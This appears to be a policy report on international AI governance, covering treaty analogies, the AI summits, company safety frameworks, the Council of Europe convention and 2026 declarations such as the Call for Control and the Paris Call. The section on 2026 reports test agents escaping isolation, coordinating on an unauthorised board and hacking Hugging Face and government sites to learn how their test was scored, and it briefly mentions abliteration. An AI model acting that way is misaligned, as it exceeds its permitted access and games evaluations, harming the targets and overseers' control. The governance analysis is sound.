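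The landmine treaty was not a failure, so the claim that safety agreements need every great power is too broad. But the ban had advantages that a halt to superintelligence would lack. Clearing a minefield in Mozambique protects the people who live there, even if the United States keeps its own mines. Dozens of countries had also made or used the weapon, so their decision to give it up mattered. Great powers had other ways to defend a border and lost little by using mines less. None of this applies to frontier AI. Two countries dominate it, and both regard it as vital. The comparison works better for rules on products, such as a ban on untested models in hospitals, because a country that adopts such rules gets most of the benefit itself.

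Even the mine ban has begun to lose members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania formally left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia and decided after its invasion of Ukraine that they might need mines to defend themselves. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text has no provision for suspension and prevents a country at war from completing a withdrawal. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed, as have about 160 other states.

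The countries that left the mine ban were among those most exposed to a powerful non-member, and they had kept the ban for years while the threat seemed remote. An AI coalition could lose members in the same way if they gave up a militarily useful system that a hostile neighbour kept. Members could leave the mine ban with six months' notice. If an AI treaty had the same notice period, AI could change considerably before a withdrawal took effect, but governments would have little time to save the treaty.

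### The nuclear weapons ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a closer parallel to the problem of superintelligence, because all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations. Austria, Mexico, Brazil, Ireland, Nigeria and South Africa led the effort, and 122 states voted for the text in July 2017. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, voted against it. The treaty came into force in January 2021 and now has more than seventy members.

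The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join. In 2020 the United States urged countries that had ratified the treaty to withdraw. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile in 2021, and China's arsenal roughly doubled between 2017 and 2025. No nuclear-armed state has given up a weapon because of the ban. The ban's supporters hope it will make nuclear weapons shameful over several decades, and some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in the companies that make them. That plan is reasonable for a weapon that has existed for eighty years, but it is too slow for people who expect superintelligence within a few years.

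Canada, Japan, Germany, Australia and South Korea all stayed out of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons because they rely on American nuclear weapons for protection. This should also worry anyone planning an AI coalition, because these countries are among its most likely members and they rely on American companies for frontier models. By contrast, Canada could lead on banning landmines partly because it did not need American mines.

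Middle powers have one source of leverage that the treaty's members lacked. AI companies want customers in countries such as Canada and Japan, whereas nuclear-armed states do not sell warheads to the public, so the treaty's members had no market to withhold. Refusing to buy AI products would not, however, stop a company or an army from training a system for its own use.

The United States and the Soviet Union led the Non-Proliferation Treaty together in 1968 despite their rivalry, and most other countries joined. France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, held out until 1992. Middle powers contributed a good deal, and Ireland in particular had campaigned for such a treaty for a decade before the superpowers adopted the idea. But the treaty had no chance of working until both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China might likewise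 come to share an interest in stopping anyone from building an AI that neither could control, though nothing they have signed so far shows that they do.

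## What summits, the G7 process and the European treaty have delivered

Middle powers started most of the international AI initiatives that existed before 2026. Canada and France proposed the first, Japan began the G7's process, and Britain, South Korea, France and India hosted the four global summits. The United States took part in all of these, and China came to the summits. Nearly all the resulting commitments were voluntary, so their effect depends on whether any company or government then did something it would not have done anyway. The clearest case is a pledge sixteen companies made in Seoul in 2024.

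### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France proposed the Global Partnership on AI in 2018, when Canada chaired the G7. The US government stayed out at first because it feared the group would burden companies with rules, then joined in 2020, partly to counter China. The partnership started that June with fifteen members, including India, Japan, Britain and the EU. It had 29 members by the end of 2022, but China never joined.

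The partnership's experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, with support from centres in Montreal and Paris. The members had promised research and practical projects to help policymakers, and they delivered some. But no company made commitments through the partnership and no government agreed to regulate companies, so it was unlikely to change how anyone built a model. In 2024 the members merged it with the AI work of the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that already hosted its secretariat.

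### Bletchley

The first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, concentrated on the most advanced models. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised to study the risks together and cooperate on policy, but did not agree to limit anything.

The agreements around the declaration achieved more than the declaration itself. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* describes how they covered new AI safety institutes, tests of AI products before release, and an international panel to report on the state of AI. Governments acted quickly. Britain turned an existing taskforce into the first institute, the United States announced its own during the summit, and the panel's work became the International AI Safety Report.

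The companies were slower to act. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release, but Politico found in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the British institute this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute has since tested many leading models, so the promise eventually changed some developers' behaviour.

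### What Seoul asked of governments and companies

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration on safety, innovation and inclusivity. China attended but did not sign.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU made a more specific promise to develop shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities pose severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They would aim to have proposals ready to discuss at the next summit, in Paris. They named two such capabilities, a model's ability to give meaningful help to people who want chemical or biological weapons and its ability to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself.

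The United States was the only leading power among the 27 signatories. India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria also signed, so the group had many of the members a large middle-power coalition would need and could have continued without the United States. But the Paris declaration contained no thresholds, and Schwab and colleagues still found none for model capabilities in 2026. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, had said that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model and countries would set those at which risks become severe, but companies did more of their part than governments did.

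At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies signed their own pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Before the Paris summit, each company had to publish a safety framework, its policy for handling severe risks from its models (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how the company would stay below them and describe what it would do if a model reached one. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

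This is a conditional promise to stop, and it covers development as well as sales. But each company chose its own thresholds, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate", and nobody was assigned to check. The commitments applied only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company with weaker models could argue that most of the text did not yet apply to it.

### Who published a framework

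METR, an American non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, kept a list of the frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table sorts the twenty signatories on that list by home country, as of early 2025, just after the deadline.

| Home country | Published a framework | Had not, or only in part |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
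| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | | Mistral AI |
| China | | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |

Nine of the eleven American companies kept the promise to publish, compared with three of the six from middle powers and none of the three from China. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The deadline was a summit hosted by France, whose best-known AI developer failed to meet it. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight of the twenty companies as having failed to publish.

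The middle-power companies had some excuse, since their models were mostly less capable than the American ones. But governments that want to hold Californian developers to a common standard would be in a stronger position if their own companies had met this one.

Some of the twelve frameworks would have existed without Seoul. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, shortly before the summit. The other nine came afterwards. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) identified only four companies with a framework that met its definition. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the twelve in 2025, and the deadline fell that February.

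That timing is good evidence that the pledge made companies act, but it is not conclusive, because the EU was drafting a code of practice at the same time. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that the draft also called for developers to write a framework, with much the same contents as the Seoul commitments. Microsoft or Meta might have expected to need one for Europe anyway. Seoul probably made them write their frameworks sooner and publish them.

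Publishing was also the easiest part of the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, judged in February 2025 that most of the original sixteen had not met every part of it. Its examples included Meta and xAI, although both had published something.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8. Low scores are partly to be expected, since those older industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most companies could do far better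 by adopting practices already in use.

Cohere's score should interest the Canadian government, which has since attached conditions to its investment in the company. The government could ask for a stronger framework in the same way, without needing any other country's agreement.

Most of the companies say only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and they often do not make clear who would decide. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, because they rely on words like "severe" without a way to measure them. This falls short of the Seoul text, which called for thresholds that someone could check. Several companies also judge risk by comparison with their competitors, so they could decide that a danger they once called intolerable had become acceptable because a rival had released something just as dangerous.

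Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. Signatories had kept the right to change their approach but had promised to explain any changes publicly. Protection against loss of control was especially weak, with companies mostly describing research they hoped to do. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, whose job in other dangerous industries is partly to resist commercial pressure.

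These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that. If a signatory delays a model, outsiders will also struggle to tell whether the reason was the Seoul pledge, the company's own caution or fear of a lawsuit. The evidence supports only the fairly small claim that the pledge led several companies to write down a safety policy and gave outsiders something specific to criticise.

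Companies have a similar record on earlier commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies that made these commitments in 2023 and 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten averaged 41 percent. The Forum publishes technical guides that help its members keep such commitments, but its members are also big companies that journalists and regulators watch closely. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Customers can see whether a picture is labelled but can't inspect a company's defences against theft.

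### From the Seoul pledge to law

Seoul's indirect effects may be larger. Two jurisdictions now have rules that refer to safety frameworks. A developer that signs the EU's code of practice must give the AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and to cover models they use only internally. Under the same law, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

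If California's law holds a company to whatever it has written, its lawyers have a reason to write as little as possible. A company that says only that it "may consider" a pause can hardly violate that commitment. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. The EU's criteria leave less room for such vagueness because the company does not choose them.

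The Seoul summit was only partly responsible for either law. As *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) explains, the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had, and lawmakers could have copied those companies directly. The summit probably helped by extending the practice of these three companies to a group of sixteen that included several of their competitors. After that, it was harder for developers to argue to legislators that the idea was unworkable.

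By January 2025, seventeen Chinese developers had made a voluntary pledge to define "safety risk baselines" and manage risks throughout a model's life. The pledge resembles the Seoul text closely enough to suggest some influence. But the three Chinese companies that signed in Seoul did not publish frameworks, so the resemblance is weak evidence of what Chinese developers do.

### Why Washington and London refused to sign in Paris

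France held the third meeting, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. It invited more than a thousand people from over a hundred countries, whereas Britain had invited about a hundred people to Bletchley. France also announced more than €109 billion of investment at the summit. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, behind the final declaration. The declaration included "safe" in a list of qualities that AI should have, but the leaders mostly discussed access to AI, jobs and the environment. Researchers who wanted to talk about loss of control did so at side events.

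The US vice-president, JD Vance, explained his government's objections in a speech, telling the other leaders that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (Hallam 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). He said American AI must stay free from ideological bias and not become a tool of censorship, and he complained that European privacy and online-content laws imposed heavy costs on small companies. He also suspected the motives of large AI companies that asked for safety rules, because such rules can keep out new competitors. CSIS reports that American officials disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to diversity and the environment.

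Washington thought the declaration would lead to too much regulation, but the British government thought it was too vague. In *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans and pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

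Many people did not believe this. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, attribute the refusal to Britain's existing preference for lighter rules than the EU's and to a strategic choice to stay close to the United States. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, struggled to find anything in the declaration that the government could disagree with. A British AI trade association welcomed the decision partly because it kept open opportunities to work with American partners.

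Britain's stated reason is consistent with some of its later actions. Within days it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact is more specific about testing and oversight than anything in the Paris text. But Britain may have wanted a tougher declaration and also been glad to avoid annoying Washington. Either way, the result for other middle powers was that the country that had started the summits, and had the strongest testing institute, stood apart from nearly all its likely partners.

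The signatories agreed to set up a platform for AI in the public interest and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. Neither initiative included any requests or requirements for frontier developers. The summit affected developers mainly because the Seoul pledge had made it the deadline for their frameworks, but none of the companies presented its framework there, preferring to show new products. Some European officials were disappointed enough to consider asking for the summits to end.

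### New Delhi

India hosted the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. This time the United States and Britain signed the declaration, as did China, and nearly ninety countries and organisations endorsed it in total. The declaration was about voluntary cooperation, much of it on spreading the benefits of AI more widely, so signing committed governments to very little, and American support returned once the text required no action from the United States.

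Several developers also made voluntary commitments there to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published usage data in 2025, so for them the first commitment mostly described what they were already doing. The second could be valuable in India or Kenya, where a safeguard that works in English may fail in a local language. Neither commitment set a limit on dangerous capabilities or followed up on the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

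### The Hiroshima process

Japan began the Hiroshima AI Process during its G7 presidency in 2023. That October the G7 published a voluntary eleven-point code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7 asks them to identify and reduce risks before and after release, report publicly what their systems can and cannot do, and share information about incidents. The code also covers security against theft, labels for AI-generated content and the protection of personal data. It doesn't specify how dangerous a model has to be before its developer should stop.

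In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework to go with the code, a seven-part questionnaire whose answers it publishes. A company explains, for instance, how it identifies risks, which managers are responsible for them and how it would deal with an incident. Twenty organisations had reported by the time the OECD analysed the first round that September. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with large Japanese companies such as NTT and Fujitsu.

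Because participating companies all answer the same questions, an official in Ottawa can compare two of them without having to work through policies organised in different ways. About fifty countries and regions, but not China, also support the process through a "Friends Group". But nobody checks the answers, and a company can complete the whole questionnaire by describing what it already does, so a finished report cannot show that the code changed anything. The reports may be most useful as a starting point for a safety institute or purchasing ministry that can ask follow-up questions.

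The reporting framework was updated in May 2026, on the margins of a meeting of G7 digital ministers. A month later the leaders met in Evian, France, and did not mention the process in any of their texts. Brookings notes the omission but doesn't explain it, and several explanations are plausible. The leaders adopted nine declarations, and their main result on AI was about protecting children online, including age-appropriate chatbot language and action against AI-generated abuse material. Their other AI discussions covered supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure. France had also brought AI executives to the leaders' table, and the executives had their own standards framework to offer. The summit also opened only three days after the American order against Anthropic, which gave the leaders a more urgent AI problem than the reporting framework.

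The OECD runs the reporting, so the process can continue without the G7 leaders, but companies may lose interest. They fill in the voluntary questionnaire partly because they think governments care about the answers, and the G7 governments that created it had just passed up an easy chance to show that they did.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only one of these initiatives meant to be binding. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join too, and the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay have signed.

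A country that joins must make sure that the use of AI within the treaty's scope respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must have measures to identify and reduce risks, and must require tests "where appropriate" before a system's first use and after major changes (Council of Europe, 2024). People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must have a way to complain and enough information to contest decisions made using it. Each country must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. It must appoint an independent body to oversee compliance, and must report to the other members within two years of joining and periodically after that. The members can discuss a poor report and make recommendations, but the treaty doesn't let them impose penalties.

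The treaty is weaker on private companies. Its full set of duties applies automatically only to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private actors, each country may choose between applying the treaty's principles and taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare its choice. Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly criticised the draft for failing to cover public and private actors equally, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*.

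Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces how negotiators lowered the level of protection from draft to draft. A study before the negotiations had favoured a loose framework on the grounds that detailed duties might be premature, could hold back innovation and would put governments off joining. Stoyanova does not think abstract duties are necessarily weak, because the European Court of Human Rights often draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets human rights law, so the convention's principles could eventually influence judgments against governments.

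The treaty would still miss most of the risks that worry people about frontier models. It does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, which covers most of the period when a developer is training and testing a model. The exemption has an exception for tests that could interfere with human rights. That exception might well cover the unsanctioned actions by AI agents that the British institute reported in July 2026, but this is legally unsettled, and the treaty is not yet in force.

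The European treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, from the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Ratification changed little inside the EU, which had already decided to carry out the treaty through the AI Act and its other existing laws. The treaty has therefore had almost no direct effect on any developer, and so far no law has wording that clearly comes from it.

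Middle powers cannot blame the United States for this delay, because the treaty can come into force without US ratification. The United States signed in 2024 but has not ratified. Canada and Japan both signed on 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit, and neither has ratified. If Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Canada ratified in December 2026, the treaty would come into force on 1 April 2027, after a three-month waiting period.

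## What the 2026 declarations commit their signatories to

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's investigation the following month found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done it mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

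*The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had also got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) mentions attempts to hack other businesses and governments, some of which succeeded.

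The attack on Hugging Face began inside one of OpenAI's own tests, which purchasing rules do not cover. It is therefore a useful case for judging whether any of the declarations that followed would have required OpenAI to act differently.

### How the Call for Control began

By mid-September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was contacting other leaders about AI. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he compared AI companies to arms manufacturers, saying that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products. A week earlier, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, had publicly warned about the speed of AI development.

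Støre texted Carney to ask for his support and got a reply within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in" (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, Wall Street Journal, 2026). Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with President Macron on Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland. Leaders and their aides told the newspaper they thought the United States was reluctant to deal with the risks of a technology driving its economy. Støre said he heard Trump saying that only beating China mattered. The organisers therefore gave distrust of Washington as one of their reasons for acting, but they left it out of the text they published.

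Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, released that text on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists its initial supporters. They were the leaders of six Nordic and Baltic countries (Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia and Latvia) and of Germany, Spain, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

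Twenty countries signed. Some accounts give 22, the number of people who signed, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The twenty countries have about half a billion people, roughly 6 percent of the world's population. The coalition proposed by the Conjecture and ControlAI researchers would not be activated below 20 percent.

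### What the leaders asked for

First, the leaders want companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. A company's protocol can make testing mandatory for its staff, but only a government can require the company to test, and none of the leaders promised to legislate.

The second demand is that governments and regional organisations develop common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. This access matters most to signatories such as Kenya and Moldova, which could not easily pay for their own tests of frontier models. The signatories called for these measures rather than promising to carry them out, although they run many of the governments in question and could have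 done so.

In the third demand, which has received the most attention, the leaders ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. Governments could meet this request by exploring the idea for years without creating an institution. No agreed thresholds exist yet, and the leaders did not propose any or decide who should write them. They also did not suggest that the institution should be able to stop a training run.

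Carney had something similar in mind. He proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, according to Zeff and colleagues.

The first demand would have done little against the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was already testing its agents before release when they escaped. Shared incident reports might have warned other developers afterwards. The leaders warned of such cases in their preamble, but their most specific demand still rests on the assumption that a model becomes dangerous when it is released.

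The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, welcomed the appeals made at the UN that week but wanted practical measures. In *Statement*, its head, Aguirre (2026), called on every country to license AI companies before they develop a system and again before they release it. He also wanted liability for companies, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself. Companies that could not meet basic safety requirements would lose access to the market.

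A signatory could put most of this into its own law without waiting for the UN, although its development licences would bind only companies that train models on its territory. The institute's headline describes world leaders calling for limits on a "superintelligence race", but in the Call for Control the leaders did not mention superintelligence or ask anyone to pause.

### Whether Britain and Japan joined

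Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that 21 countries and the European Commission had signed by the day after the launch. Britain, Japan, France, India, the United States and China had not signed. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* (2026) made France's absence its headline.

The Call for Control stayed open for other leaders to endorse, but there is no sign that Britain or Japan did so that autumn. In November both signed the Paris Call, which lists the Call for Control among several efforts that helped lead to it, but this does not amount to signing the earlier text. Three days later, Britain and Norway signed a bilateral statement on AI that didn't mention the Call for Control, which would be a surprising omission if Britain had recently joined an initiative that Norway had started.

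The obvious difference between the two texts is that the Call for Control proposes an international institution. The White House was already pressing G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, and Britain wanted American support for its own G20 plan. Signing the Call for Control would have made that support harder to get. This explanation fits France less well, since Macron was pressing for stronger controls at the UN that same week. France may have preferred to lead its own initiative.

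### The meetings at the United Nations

The UN had begun its own process before the September declarations. On 6 and 7 July, governments, companies, academics and civil-society groups met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They had a preliminary report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN-backed group of experts. The panel found more than forty types of AI governance instrument around the world. Most governance was voluntary, and much of it took place inside companies. The panel also warned that there were no robust mechanisms for evaluating autonomous AI agents.

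The meeting produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) explains that smaller coalitions could work on specific problems, such as watermarking AI-generated content or sharing computing power, and offer their results to everyone else. Costa Rica suggested aiming for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would agree on terminology, make their risk categories comparable and connect their incident reports. They would also document AI systems consistently and evaluate them in several languages.

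Costa Rica's suggestion sets one of the few goals with a target date in 2026 diplomacy. The goal is sensible, because two countries cannot usefully compare incident reports if one counts an agent's failed attempt to break into a network and the other counts only successful ones. But the suggestion does not oblige anyone to do the work. Chatham House concedes that the process cannot bind the United States or China, or compete with the groupings each of them leads. The process could also lose priority under a new Secretary-General, although only the General Assembly could abolish it. Chatham House wants the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to lead the follow-up.

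The tone had changed by the time the General Assembly opened in September. According to Aguirre, the scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" and cited the Hugging Face attack. António Guterres used his last address to world leaders as Secretary-General to call for "responsible pacing" of AI. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern the technology. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China was not opposed to international oversight within the UN. This position carried little risk for China because American opposition made it unlikely that anyone would soon ask Beijing to accept inspectors.

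On 23 September, the Security Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. One of these companies had lost control of its agents, which had attacked another of the three. All three men asked for international cooperation, with common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose obligations on every member state, but a briefing imposes none, and the United States and China can each veto a resolution. The meeting's more practical effect may have been to prepare the companies for Paris. All three signed the Paris Call seven weeks later, and it covers much of what their chief executives had requested.

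### The wording of the Paris Call

Macron hosted the next meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November. About fifty political leaders, executives and researchers took part, many by video. The resulting text differs from the Call for Control in that companies signed it alongside governments and the signatories made promises of their own.

The Paris Call has three main commitments, on evaluation, responsibility and early warning. None is legally binding, and the text contains no penalties, but some promises are specific enough that an outsider could check whether the signatories had kept them. In the table, a duty is something signatories "commit" or "agree" to do. An intention is something they are "committed to" working towards, or that "would" happen. A recognition is something they only accept as true or important. The table follows the full text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris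 Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| Commitment | Duties | Intentions | Recognitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format; create a public repository | Establish a common framework for evaluation and risk management, with shared technical standards; reinforce technical cooperation | The role of the international network of testing institutes |
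| Responsibility | Ensure compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise; for developers, disclose capabilities, limits and known risks, support independent evaluation and build shutdown mechanisms | For developers, work on clear governance with independent oversight | The principle of accountability; the need for clear liability law; the danger of removing safeguards; the importance of monitoring and internal testing |
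| Early warning | For governments, offer whistleblowers safe channels | Share information, report incidents and build warning systems | The need for rapid alerts; the value of better incident reporting and of exploring a new mechanism |

The promise to publish findings is the most useful part of the first commitment. A standard format would make results easier to compare, and a public repository would help countries that cannot run the tests themselves. But signatories can withhold anything they consider sensitive, and an institute or company could use that exception to hide an embarrassing finding.

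The common framework for evaluation is more ambitious but has no deadline. It would cover loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is the clearest support governments gave in 2026 for building shared tests and standards now.

### What the developers promised

The second commitment requires developers to build ways to shut down model operations within their control, and these must work "during training and internal use". This goes beyond the Call for Control, which requires companies to run tests only before release. The commitment also applies fairly directly to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. It would have required OpenAI to build a way to stop them quickly if the company lacked one.

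However, the developers did not agree on when they would use these mechanisms. The text lists restrictions, pauses and shutdowns as possible uses, but doesn't tie any of them to a particular capability or incident. A company could therefore install a shutdown mechanism and not use it when a model did something alarming.

Developers must also disclose known risks and support independent evaluation. They agreed to support evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives evaluators a few days with a finished model could reasonably claim to comply. Nichols's description of the firms as agreeing to permit "some independent testing" is about right.

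The strongest wording concerns national safety standards. The signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance", throughout a model's life, with standards that competent national authorities set or recognise. This could matter if a middle power wrote a demanding standard. If Canada, for example, set limits on dangerous behaviour during training, it could point to the commitment that Cohere and OpenAI signed. OpenAI might reply that the competent authority for a model trained in California is American, and the text does not specify which country's standards apply. The commitment requires nothing where no authority has set a standard.

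The developers acknowledge that open-weight models are at risk of "abliteration", a technique for editing a model's internal numbers so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but they do not commit to preventing it. They add that open-weight development benefits research, innovation and safety. Several signatories, including Mistral AI, publish open-weight models, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing them. These companies would have found a firm duty to prevent abliteration hard to accept and perhaps impossible to carry out, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

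### The weak promise on incidents

The summer's break-ins were an obvious reason to agree on incident reporting, and the preamble calls the need for "tangible and immediate results" on it urgent. Yet the third commitment, which covers incident reporting, is the vaguest of the three. The signatories recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information about serious ones, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

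The text does not define a serious incident, set a reporting deadline or say who should receive reports. If the Hugging Face attack had happened in December, OpenAI could have waited weeks to tell the French government without clearly breaking its commitment. The information shared would cover close calls and other warning signs as well as actual harm, which would be useful if someone acted on it.

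Governments made one firm promise here, to offer secure and confidential channels for people who raise concerns about systemic risks on reasonable grounds. These whistleblowers should not have to fear legal or professional retaliation. A government can set up a channel without company help, so this should be one of the easiest promises to check. Protecting an employee in San Francisco who contacts an official in Ottawa would be much harder, since Canadian employment law does not apply to her job.

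The versions of the text also differ by a word. The French and Dutch versions list verification among the areas that urgently need results. The word is in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) but not in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The difference has no practical effect, because the three commitments provide no means of verification apart from the independent evaluations that developers will support where appropriate.

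### Who signed the Paris Call

The official pages also list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and notes that the list is still changing. The Dutch government's later page, dated 10 November, adds Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone. Nine governments therefore signed, although most news reports said six.

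The Dutch page lists nine companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, appears on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one, and neither government explains the difference. The Canadian page also names four research and civil-society groups as supporters, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation.

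Only five countries signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call: Norway, Finland, Canada, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Germany, Australia, Singapore and a dozen others that had called for tighter control in September did not sign the more specific text in November. Some may not have been at the meeting, and they can still join, so not signing doesn't prove that they lost interest. But the five have a combined population of only about 70 million, a small market with which to pressure American developers. Adding France, Japan and the United Kingdom raises the total to over 300 million.

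Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, still took part in the discussions. This gave European leaders a chance to make their case to a senior member of the administration, but it did not commit the United States to anything.

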